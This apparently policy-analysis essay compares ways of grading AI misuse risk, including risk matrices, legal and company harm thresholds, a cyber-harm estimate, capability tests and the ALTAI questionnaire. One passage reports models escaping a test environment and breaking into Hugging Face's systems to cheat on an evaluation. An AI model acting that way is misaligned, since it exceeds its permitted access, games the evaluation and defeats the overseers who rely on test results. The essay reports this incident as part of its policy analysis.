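The probability of misuse is the hardest of the three to estimate. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that attackers often know things we don't, so nobody can produce valid probabilities for actions that depend on that knowledge. Wide bands make the rating less sensitive to errors in the estimate, but they don't solve this problem. If the chance of misuse in the example is 2.5% instead of 4%, the rating stays the same, and if it is ten times lower, the rating falls only from 5 to 4. But if an attacker has found a weakness that the assessor missed, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

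Wide bands correct the error with scenarios A and B. Suppose the victims die instead of being injured. Both likelihoods are now in the top band, 90 deaths is level 2 and 10 deaths is level 1, so A gets a 5 and B gets a 4. The scale also extends far beyond where many matrices stop. The oil industry researchers describe a top band that starts at $20 million, so a $50 billion disaster would fall in the same band as a $20 million one.

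However, a risk just above the edge of a band can still get a higher rating than one just below it that has more expected deaths. An 11% chance of 21 deaths (2.3 expected deaths) gets a 5, while a 99% chance of 19 deaths (18.8 expected deaths) gets a 4. Risks inside one cell can differ even more. The cell for level 2 severity and the highest likelihood covers anything from 2 to almost 700 expected deaths.

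Wide bands are still ordinal grades, so assessors can't add up the ratings. Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest level that any scenario reached, so that harmless scenarios don't dilute the worst. This is sensible, but a model with one scenario at level 6 gets the same headline figure as a model with fifty. Only the accompanying table, which counts the scenarios in each cell, shows the difference.

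Readers may also misjudge what the levels mean, for example by taking likelihood level 6 to be twice as likely as level 3, when on this scale it is a thousand times as likely. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93% for ordinary ones. In their own experiments, labels that grow with the quantity, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, helped people understand a matrix.

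Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people have trouble telling very low probabilities apart, and that other assessors may not reproduce the same ratings. They think a documented order-of-magnitude estimate is still more useful than calling a risk "plausible". That seems right, as long as assessors record the probabilities they multiplied, so that a reader can dispute the 4% estimate and not just the final rating of 5.

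### Three rules for ranking risks

A matrix also contains a value judgement about how much severity should count. In the table by Wisakanto and colleagues, a 1-in-50-million chance of killing 500 million people gets a 6, and a 95% chance of killing 600 people gets a 5. The expected deaths are 10 and 570, so ranking by expected harm would reverse the order. Both orders are arithmetically correct, but they use different rules for what makes one risk worse than another.

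Two invented cases show how the rules differ. In the first, there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that someone uses an AI system to kill ten million people. In the second, there is a 95% chance that misuse causes 100,000 people to lose the equivalent of 20 healthy days each, for instance through weeks of anxiety after strangers spread fake nudes of them.

| Rule | Mass-casualty event | Widespread moderate harm |
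|---|---|---|
| Rank by expected harm | Second | First |
| Let severity outweigh likelihood | First | Second |
| Set a ceiling of 1 in 10 million on mass-casualty events | Over the limit, so the company must reduce it | No limit applies |

**Expected harm.** If each death costs 40 years, or 14,600 days, the mass-casualty event has an expected harm of 146,000 days a year. The widespread harm comes to 1.9 million days, 13 times as much. The case for ranking this way has three premises:

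1. All the harms fit on one scale.
2. A lost day counts the same whoever loses it, and whether the harm falls on a few people or many.
3. The assessor knows the probabilities well enough to multiply them.

If these premises hold and the two risks cost the same to reduce, any other order leaves people worse off on average. Many people reject the second premise because they don't think any number of bad weeks is as bad as a death. But the third premise is the weakest for rare catastrophes. The ranking above reverses if the chance of the mass-casualty event is greater than about 1 in 77,000, and an assessor could not tell from any record of past attacks whether the true figure is 1 in a million or 1 in 50,000.

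Expected harm can depend mostly on the outcomes with the least evidence. Suppose misuse has a 1-in-10 chance of killing 10 people, and each outcome with ten times as many deaths is one-fifth as likely. The first outcome contributes one expected death, the next two, then four, and so on. The first eight outcomes add up to 255 expected deaths, and 128 of those come from the eighth, a roughly 1-in-780,000 chance of killing 100 million people. An assessor who leaves out the eighth outcome as too speculative cuts the estimate by about half, and one who adds a ninth about doubles it.

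An average can also obscure the risk of a catastrophe. The mass-casualty event has ten expected deaths a year, but it would kill ten million people in the year it happened and nobody in other years. Because almost every year has no deaths, the record looks like proof of safety until the event occurs.

Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies that can't address every human rights impact at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become impossible to remedy if action were delayed. Severity is judged by scale, scope and whether the harm can be remedied. One premise of this approach is that small benefits to many people can't cancel a grave wrong to someone else. Another, which matters more for misuse, is that we usually know more about how bad an attack would be than about how likely it is. Brown and Cox's point about attackers supports this second premise.

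Taken strictly, the rule goes too far. The mass-casualty event would still come first if its chance were one in a trillion, as would every other imaginable catastrophe, and the company would never address the 100,000 people it is almost certain to harm. Someone therefore has to decide which catastrophes are plausible enough to count, and that decision depends on likelihood. The UN's criteria are less extreme because they include scope, so harm to 100,000 people can be severe even if each person recovers.

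Wisakanto and colleagues' table is a compromise, since it gives severity extra weight but still counts likelihood. If we treat the two million lost days as equal to 137 deaths, both cases get a 5.

A company could set a ceiling on the probability of a given harm. For example, it could decide that the yearly chance of its system helping someone kill more than a million people must stay below 1 in 10 million, however useful the system is. US aviation rules on catastrophic failures already work this way. The main premise is that some losses are too large to compensate for or recover from. The rule also assumes that an assessor can show that a probability is below the limit without knowing its exact value, which is sometimes realistic. Wisakanto and colleagues, for instance, accept a very low likelihood estimate if there is evidence that the system lacks an ability the attack requires.

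The risk of the mass-casualty event is ten times this limit, so the company has to reduce it or withhold the system. Someone who ranks risks by expected harm would object that the reduction prevents only nine expected deaths a year, and that the same money might spare thousands of people weeks of anxiety. But the figure of nine depends on the probability that nobody can check.

A ceiling does not help the 100,000 people, because it ignores every harm below the catastrophic level, even a certain one. It works best combined with expected harm. The company first checks irreversible outcomes against the ceiling, then ranks the other outcomes, whose probabilities are higher and easier to check, by expected harm.

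Even with a combined rating, no single company can limit the total risk from all providers. If twenty providers each keep the chance that their system contributes to a mass-casualty event just below 1 in 10 million, the chance that at least one system does so could be almost 1 in 500,000. Someone other than the providers would have to set a limit on the total and divide it among them.

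## Thresholds at which a harm counts as severe in law and company policy

Some governments and AI companies have already set thresholds for severe harm. Crossing a threshold triggers an action, such as a report to the authorities, extra safeguards or a ban on release, and how high the threshold should be depends on the action. For example, one death is reason enough to file a report, but it is too low a threshold for banning a product, because it would rule out cars.

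### Harm, risk and capability

A threshold can apply to the harm that a system causes, to the risk of that harm, or to what the system is capable of. Here are invented examples for cyberattacks:

| Threshold on | Example | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | Deaths and injuries, and whether the AI system contributed to them |
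| Risk | The chance of such an attack exceeds 1 in 100,000 a year | How many people would try, how often they would succeed, and how much damage they would do |
| Capability | The model can break into a simulated company network without human help | The model's success rate in tests |

A harm threshold is the easiest to check after an incident, but by then people are already hurt. A risk threshold is closest to what an assessor wants to know, but it requires a scenario model, which involves guesswork. Developers can check a capability threshold before release, which is probably why companies prefer it.

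The three can lead to different conclusions about the same system. A model that can break into networks poses almost no risk of misuse while it runs on a single locked-down computer. If a mediocre image generator has a hundred million users, some may use it to humiliate thousands of people, even though it crosses no capability threshold.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier proposal for combining a threshold for expected harm with a threshold for capability. Society first decides how much expected harm it will accept. Researchers then use risk models to work out which capability would push expected harm above that limit, and developers test for that capability. This keeps the test practical and gives a reason for where the capability threshold is set.

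### A single death in the EU, more than 50 casualties in California

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
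- serious harm to property or the environment

This is a harm threshold, and one victim is enough to meet it. The word "indirectly" means it also covers a patient injured because a program misread a scan and a doctor prescribed the wrong treatment as a result. The Act doesn't define "serious harm" to health, so a lot depends on the Commission's guidance, published in draft in September 2025.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. This duty will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

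California sets a much higher threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of the largest models. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

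California's definition of "catastrophic risk" is mostly a harm threshold. The law puts numbers on the casualties and damage, but the likelihood only has to be "foreseeable and material". One developer could treat a chance of 1 in 1,000 as material and another a chance of 1 in a million. Developers also choose their own safeguards. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and as Anterola and colleagues point out, California penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing a standard that all developers share. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that California's implementation of the law will influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

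New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same figures. The version that the state's legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 people, and New York later lowered it to 51 to match California's. Having the same threshold in both states is useful to companies, but it isn't evidence that the number is right, since no new finding about catastrophic harm prompted the change.

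The definition's two thresholds, 50 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion in damage, imply that each person is equivalent to $20 million, whether they die or survive with a serious injury. The definition also doesn't combine the two kinds of harm. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both thresholds, though most people would think it worse than one that did $1.1 billion of damage and hurt nobody.

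A draft federal bill uses similar figures to limit when the government could block a model. Anthropic has lobbied Congress for the bill, which would allow a block only if at least 50 people are at risk of imminent serious harm or death, or if the model could cause at least $1 billion in property damage, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). California's threshold determines which risks a company has to plan for, whereas a high threshold in the draft bill would protect companies rather than the public, because it would restrict the government.

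### Severe harm in company frameworks

Companies tend to set even higher thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A death toll of 500 would be ten times California's threshold but still below OpenAI's.

OpenAI doesn't wait for harm on that scale before acting, because its working thresholds concern capability. Anterola and colleagues collected the wording that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were using in mid-2026:

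| Company | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Uplift for people with low to medium resources, with the same "severe scale" of expected harm |
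| Anthropic | None in its main policy | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, with serious potential for catastrophic damage |

Google DeepMind's threshold is a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but it doesn't include a number. OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, so the same model could cross it without crossing Google DeepMind's.

For its biological threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, which didn't include today's chatbots. This makes the threshold stricter than it looks, because OpenAI can't argue that its model adds nothing to what rivals already offer. OpenAI's cyber threshold has no such comparison.

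OpenAI and Anthropic also have higher thresholds than these. A model crosses Anthropic's upper biological threshold if it gives significant help towards weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of "past catastrophes such as COVID-19". In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that many models already provide "significant help" of this kind if the wording is taken literally. The company decided that the literal reading didn't capture the risks it was worried about, judged that Claude Opus 4.7 hadn't crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but a threshold doesn't commit the company to much if it can reinterpret the wording after seeing the test results.

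Companies have also sometimes responded to uncertainty by assuming that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having crossed its lower biological threshold without definitive evidence that it had, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. This is cautious, but outsiders need to know whether "crossed" describes a finding or a precaution.

Other companies differ even more. When Jackson and colleagues compared cyber thresholds in January 2026, Meta based its own on outcomes such as large-scale fraud. xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without specifying any threshold. The Berkeley team's main complaint is that company thresholds typically aren't based on specific threat models, while government ones are vague. They want quantitative thresholds, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one.

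### What falls between the definitions

Suppose strangers use an image generator to make fake nudes of a pupil, who becomes so depressed that she can't attend school for a year. This harm does not meet most of the thresholds above, but a human rights assessor could call it severe because it is grave and hard to remedy, even though it happened to only one person.

Under the EU AI Act, a year of severe depression could reasonably count as serious harm to a person's health, since the definition isn't limited to physical injury. But the reporting duty in Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and an ordinary image generator usually isn't one. The EU has also prohibited nudification apps, but this ban on the worst products doesn't create any record of individual injuries.

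The case falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. It has one victim rather than the required 51, and the image generator did none of the three things the definition lists, because a person directed it. The definition also requires a single incident, so it would still not apply if 10,000 pupils suffered the same injury, each caused by a different user. Nor would it cover a companion chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations.

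SB 53 sets a lower threshold for some events. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state, which includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury to even one person. The word "bodily" limits the injury to physical harm, so a model that escaped control and drove someone into a mental breakdown might not qualify.

Victims of psychological injury may still be able to sue, and in many places prosecutors can charge the offender. But a company that copies its severity scale from these definitions will have no grade for psychological harm that ruins a year of someone's life.

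### Turning company wording into yearly harm

Anterola and colleagues wanted to compare company thresholds on one scale. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success, much as the SaferAI team does. They subtract the harm that would happen without AI, add up the differences, and multiply by a factor for how the company releases the model:

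extra harm = s × sum of (harm with AI − harm without AI)

The factor s is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public online service. It is lower if the company vets its customers, and can be above 1 if people can download the model, copy it and remove its safeguards.

Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals attempt 10,000 ransomware attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $500 million. With a publicly available model, they attempt 11,000 and 6% succeed, which raises the total by $160 million to $660 million. If vetting users cuts that increase by 90%, the model adds $16 million a year.

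The factor s measures the share of harm that gets through, which can be much larger than the share of users admitted. If a company admits only 1,000 of 100,000 applicants, or 1%, but those 1,000 include half of the applicants who would have done damage, s is still about 0.5.

To estimate the harm without AI, the researchers start from about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They regard the FBI's 2024 figure of $16.6 billion as a lower bound because it includes only losses that victims reported. They then divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add.

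For a model on public release, the answer is $67.9 billion a year. Staying under $1 billion, the figure in the two state laws, would require

1 / 67.9 ≈ 1.5%

of the exposure that public release brings. For a limit of $500 million, it would be 0.74%. The researchers conclude that public release is above the acceptable range for the most advanced models and that use inside the company is the only option clearly below it. Access for vetted customers might be enough, if independent audits showed how often criminals get past identity checks, steal accounts or trick the safeguards. The 1.5% is a target for such audits, and no existing system of vetted access has been shown to reach it.

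### How much weight the 1.5% can bear

The permitted exposure depends heavily on its inputs. It rises to about 7.4% if the global damage is $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, and falls to about 0.7% if the damage is $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for the effects of AI and the release factors, and divided the damage among the ten kinds of attack so that it added up to $500 billion. They didn't run the simulation that would turn these guesses into a range.

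The researchers also left out defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws. About 73% of the extra harm comes from phishing, business e-mail fraud and common malware, where they think AI defences are most mature. If defences cancelled all of that, $18.25 billion of extra harm would remain, and the permitted exposure would be about 5.5%, which public release would still far exceed.

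The comparison with California's $1 billion threshold is weaker than the arithmetic, because the threshold is for property damage from one incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. A million frauds of $1,000 each add up to $1 billion, though none is close to catastrophic. The starting figure also includes what companies spend on cyber defence, which isn't property damage. The researchers acknowledge all this and use the $1 billion only as a reference point.

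A billion dollars is a very low threshold, however. It is 0.2% of $500 billion, so any model that made global cybercrime even slightly worse would exceed it. This is why the verdict on public release stays the same whichever inputs are changed. If the study had used OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" as its threshold, public release of the same model would have passed. The study makes a more convincing case for how to compare release options than for where to set the limit.

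The capability threshold they propose is based on TLO, a simulated company network that a model has to break into and take over in 32 steps, rather than on these dollar figures. A model reaches the lowest level if it can complete all 32 steps within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so until 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

The two companies' policies treated these results differently. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having crossed its cyber threshold and added safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on the test but triggered nothing, because Anthropic's main policy had no cyber threshold to cross. Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway, so a missing threshold doesn't prove that a company will be careless. It does mean that outsiders had no written commitment to hold the company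 to. (Jackson and colleagues note that Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, which sorts AI-enabled cyber offences into risk tiers.)

A test with ten attempts can easily miss a dangerous model, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The threshold requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to stop one lucky success from triggering it. But with the kind of interval used, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the requirement doesn't prevent this. Models also complete more steps when they are allowed to run for longer, so a model that fails at the test's fixed computing budget may succeed for a criminal who can pay for more.

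### Why biology gets no figure

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and stopped before producing a number. There are records of how often cybercriminals attack, how often they succeed and how much the attacks cost. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that none of these three quantities can be observed. Experts can still estimate them, but nobody can check the estimates against events.

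There is also no biological equivalent of TLO. The researchers divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. The tests that many companies share mostly cover knowledge and planning. On a test of practical virology, the best models score about 52%, against roughly 22% for experts, but these scores provide little information about the physical work. Anthropic's own trials come closer to covering the whole process. Participants' plans scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The next model did slightly worse. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the rise and the fall may both be due to chance.

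The researchers describe a future threshold that would apply if, in a simulation based on experts' estimates, AI raised the chance of a successful attack by more than a set factor, such as two. The increase would have to come mainly from the stages that require physical work or hands-on skill. The researchers argue that further help with planning makes little difference while those stages remain so hard.

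That argument needs a qualification, because when the chances of success at several stages are multiplied, doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance. If AI raises the chance of planning an attack successfully from 50% to 100%, and the chance of completing everything else is 1%, the overall chance rises from 0.5% to 1%. That is still small, but the proposed threshold is supposed to detect such a doubling. Once the chance of successful planning reaches 100%, further increases have to come from the other stages. The researchers see signs that they will, as AI tools for designing proteins and automating laboratories improve.

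Declining to publish a number was the right decision, but it doesn't mean the risk is low. The study's future threshold would target mass-casualty attacks, as the companies' wording does, so it could miss an attack that killed 60 people, even though that exceeds California's limit.

### A proposed American hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy document from November 2026 that names no sponsor, proposed that the US government, rather than companies, should set the levels. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define a common scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards that each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months,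 with a plan for implementing it. Federal examiners based inside the leading companies would then check whether the safeguards matched each model's level.

The proposal is based on two existing classification systems. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories according to whether an accident could have significant consequences beyond the site, across the site or only in the immediate area. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets four biosafety levels for laboratories, from basic precautions for harmless microbes to full isolation for the deadliest viruses.

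Both systems show that a government can tie safeguards to hazards without waiting for a disaster, but AI models are harder to classify. Engineers can classify a nuclear facility largely by the type and amount of radioactive material it holds. No comparable quantity exists for an AI model, because its abilities depend on the tools people connect to it and on how skilfully testers bring them out. Those abilities also change faster than the danger of a virus, which stays roughly the same from year to year. The best models went from completing no TLO attacks to completing six in ten within a few months, so a level assigned at release could soon be out of date.

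The document doesn't mention that biosafety levels describe the containment a particular piece of work needs, not just how dangerous the microbe is. Growing large amounts of a virus, for example, may call for a higher level than testing a patient's sample for it. By the same reasoning, an AI model would get a higher level if anyone could download it than if only vetted researchers could use it. Anterola and colleagues' release factor reflects the same idea.

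Six months is enough time to write definitions, but probably not to produce the missing evidence on biology, so the agencies might have to start with rough levels and revise them often. Even rough levels would stop each company from choosing its own, and a company that chooses strict thresholds can lose customers to a laxer competitor. Britain has the same gap. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first in its list of ten gaps, ahead of incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems.

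### Do catastrophe thresholds push present harms aside?

The American scale would have no level for fraud, stalking or fake nudes. This omission would fit a pattern Domino and Weedon describe. They argue that talk of future catastrophes distracts from the harm AI already does to people and their rights. When people treat risk as a property of the model, they look to technical safeguards and the companies' own experts, and pay less attention to accountability and remedies for victims.

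Domino and Weedon give two examples from the summer of 2026. After Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the US government issued an export control order over a possible way around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access. The government later lifted the restrictions without setting out a clear process or standard of evidence. Some weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Domino and Weedon say that public discussion of both cases focused much more on what the models could do than on the human decisions involved or the people affected.

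The examples support their point about public debate, but they don't show that work on catastrophes reduces work on other harms. The EU has done both, banning nudification apps and regulating the most capable models. The first example can even be read as an argument for thresholds, since a published threshold would have given Anthropic and its customers a standard for judging the order.

High thresholds also make sense for drastic measures. If one grave injury were enough to justify shutting down a general-purpose model, a government could shut down every widely used one. Officials would then have to decide case by case which models to spare, and such wide discretion also endangers people's rights.

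The critics have a stronger case when a catastrophe threshold is the only one a company uses. A risk register that starts at 50 deaths leaves out the pupil who missed a year of school. It can also miss most of the total harm. Anterola and colleagues estimate that common crimes against ordinary people and small firms account for nearly three quarters of the extra damage, although that share partly reflects how the researchers divided up the baseline.

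A company can avoid the problem by setting a separate threshold for each action. One credible report of grave physical or psychological injury could be enough to start an investigation. A pattern of similar injuries could require new safeguards, even if each injury came from a separate incident. The company could then use the thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion only to decide whether to release a model.

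## How assessment questionnaires ask about misuse and severity

Companies usually record their estimates, grades and thresholds on a form, and its questions influence what they look for. ALTAI is a good test case because several research teams have filled it in and published what happened.

### Filling in ALTAI

An organisation can work through ALTAI as a document or on a prototype website that Barry O'Sullivan's team built at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork, Ireland. *How to complete ALTAI*, the website's instruction page by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, recommends a team with varied skills, such as developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. It does not suggest including security specialists, who have practice in thinking like attackers, or people the system might harm.

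Questions on a white background cover the system's features. Answers to blue questions contribute to the recommendations the site produces at the end, and where the text is red, the organisation rates its own compliance with a requirement. The site then draws a radar chart with seven axes, one for each requirement. The results are confidential, and the expert group says they are only meant to help an organisation find areas for improvement.

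The questions on misuse and criticality levels are on the same axis as those on cybersecurity, accuracy, reliability and fall-back plans. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, note that the site doesn't show how much each answer counts towards a score, or what it does with typed answers. If the 21 main questions on this axis counted equally, an organisation that had done everything except consider misuse would lose at most about 5% of its score. It might lose nothing if the score depends only on the self-rating in red.

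### SMIRK, a car that brakes for pedestrians

Borg and colleagues applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype for emergency braking. SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit in less than four seconds. When it detects one, a neural network examines a camera image, and the car brakes if the network recognises a pedestrian. A separate program, the "safety cage", rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

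The researchers imagined a supplier, Company X, that develops SMIRK for a car maker. Two students drafted the answers, two researchers revised them with attention to ethics, and four industry engineers checked the result.

Borg and colleagues answer the risk questions by saying that Company X must define its risks and risk levels according to ISO 26262 and get a safety certificate. Because SMIRK relies on machine learning, it must also meet ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. They say that certification under the two standards covers all the remaining questions on general safety, including those on misuse and criticality levels.

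For accidents, this is largely right. To get the certificates, Company X would have to grade each hazard and consider drivers who rely on the system too much. Few companies could answer the criticality question as well.

The claim fails for deliberate attacks, because the two standards don't cover them. Borg and colleagues discuss attacks under a different ALTAI heading and assign them to ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle security standard. They warn that sudden braking on a motorway could be disastrous, and want outside experts to check for poisoned training data and for attacks that reconstruct the data from the model. The car maker would lead most of this work, because SMIRK uses the car's network. So to answer the question about malicious use, someone has to read three standards together and two companies have to share their results.

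Even three certificates could leave gaps. Suppose someone puts a life-size figure that reflects radar and looks human to the camera beside a motorway. SMIRK might brake hard, and the car behind might crash into it. The safety and security teams could each leave this threat to the other, especially if the security team concentrates on networks and software. The safety cage may not help either, since the attacker wants the figure to resemble the pedestrians in the training data.

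A later version of SMIRK would allow another kind of misuse because it would upload camera data to Company X every night. An employee with access could search the recordings for a former partner's car, even if SMIRK worked perfectly and nobody had broken into anything. Borg and colleagues propose good privacy measures, such as blurring faces and logging who opens the data and why, but they don't grade how severely the person could be harmed if these measures fail. The first two versions don't carry this risk because they have no network connection, so the right answer to ALTAI's question depends on the version.

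Borg and colleagues recommend separate variants of ALTAI for the concept, development and operation of a system. They also recommend versions for different industries and a clearer structure that splits the overloaded requirement on robustness and safety. The variants for different stages matter most for misuse. Company X is fictional and its certificates are only planned, so its answer describes what it intends to find out. A real company that answered this way during design would have to answer again once it had results.

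### Criticisms and replies

Radclyffe and colleagues think ALTAI is a great step forward because it turns principles into questions about what an organisation does, and its recommendations give beginners a starting point. But they object that it doesn't consider how risky a system is compared with others. A program that assigns airline seats and one that flies the plane could both score 3 out of 5 for robustness and safety and get identical charts, although a weakness in the flight program could kill everyone on board.

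An airline that owns both programs and can afford to improve only one this year needs to know how bad the consequences of each weakness could be, and the chart doesn't show this. One could reply that the expert group never meant the chart for comparing systems. That is a fair answer to outsiders who misread the chart, but it doesn't help the airline decide which program to improve.

ALTAI also relies on self-assessment. Radclyffe and colleagues cite the norm that "one does not mark one's own homework", and want independent auditors like those who check company accounts. They accept that self-assessment is simple and cheap. This is an advantage because a small company that would never pay for an audit might still spend a day on a questionnaire.

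However, in arguing for ALTAI, they suggest that after a failure, a company with a strong score could say it had done everything reasonably expected of it. That makes self-marking risky, because companies have a reason to mark themselves generously and nobody checks the marks. An auditor alone wouldn't solve this. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) relays the criticism that ALTAI has no assessment criterion. Without one, an auditor could confirm that a company had assessed misuse, but not that it had done so well enough.

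ALTAI recommends a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation starts on the questions, but a bad result doesn't lower the score. Radclyffe and colleagues call this an urgent oversight. Rights could reasonably be kept out of the score, since good data management shouldn't offset a violation of someone's rights. But then a failed rights assessment should stop the process, and in ALTAI it has no consequence.

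The complaint that the tool judges start-ups by the same standard as multinationals is less convincing for misuse. A start-up may need less paperwork, but if its app helps a stalker find someone, the victim is in as much danger as if a large company had made it.

### What happened when other teams used it

*Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (Bousdekis, Foosherian and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a voice assistant for quality-control staff at the appliance maker Whirlpool. A team with business and technical backgrounds filled in the ALTAI questionnaire on its website. The assistant scored lowest on human agency and oversight and on societal and environmental well-being, yet the site made no recommendations on either.

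Bousdekis and colleagues suggest that some questions didn't apply to their system, or had no answer that described it accurately, but that the answers still affected the score. Another possible explanation, based on the website's colour code, is that the chart reflects the red self-ratings while the recommendations depend on the blue questions. A team could then give itself a low mark without triggering any advice. In both cases, a company that relied on the recommendations to find its weaknesses would miss the two shown on its chart.

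The same two requirements scored lowest in *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026), at 3.66 and 3.75. The researchers responded partly by adding a disclaimer affirming respect for human autonomy, and saw no need for changes under the other five requirements, including safety. Yet authorities sometimes use dental age estimates to decide whether a young migrant is a child. If officials trusted the software too much, they could place a child among adults. A disclaimer doesn't show how likely that is or how badly the child could be hurt.

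The SMIRK team had already judged that several questions on human agency, and all of those on society and the environment, were irrelevant to a braking system. Low scores on these two axes may therefore reflect how well the questions fit a system more than how dangerous it is. Three cases are too few to be sure, and none of them involved a product that large numbers of people have a reason to abuse.

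Bousdekis and colleagues also object that ALTAI treats an AI system as software and neglects the people and workplace around it. This is a serious weakness for assessing misuse, because misuse depends on who those people are and what they want.

Organisations still use ALTAI. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (October 2026), a training framework, sorts technical and organisational measures under ALTAI's requirements. That should help people who know what problem they have, but a company can adopt every measure listed without estimating any risk.

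### How four other assessments ask

Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* when they automate administrative decisions. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, is a catalogue for developers and auditors. ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), is an international standard that ISO (2025) describes as guidance.

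Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. These deployers are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

| | Likelihood of misuse | Severity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
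| ALTAI | Asks whether the organisation assessed the risk | Asks whether it defined levels, but supplies none | None required |
| Canada | An indicator for the risk of exploitation, but no probability | Points for impacts, their duration and whether they are reversible | Documents on request |
| Fraunhofer | Probability of malfunctions, including those due to foreseeable misuse | Low, medium or high, then detailed criteria | Documents, test reports and descriptions of processes |
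| ISO/IEC 42005 | A heading for the impact of foreseeable misuse, none for its likelihood | Organisations set their own impact scales | A documented assessment, as a recommendation |
| Article 27 | Only through the Act's definition of risk | Only through the same definition | Results go to the authorities, without test reports |

Canada's questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The percentage of risk points a system receives places it in one of four impact levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for its measures, the risk score is reduced by 15%.

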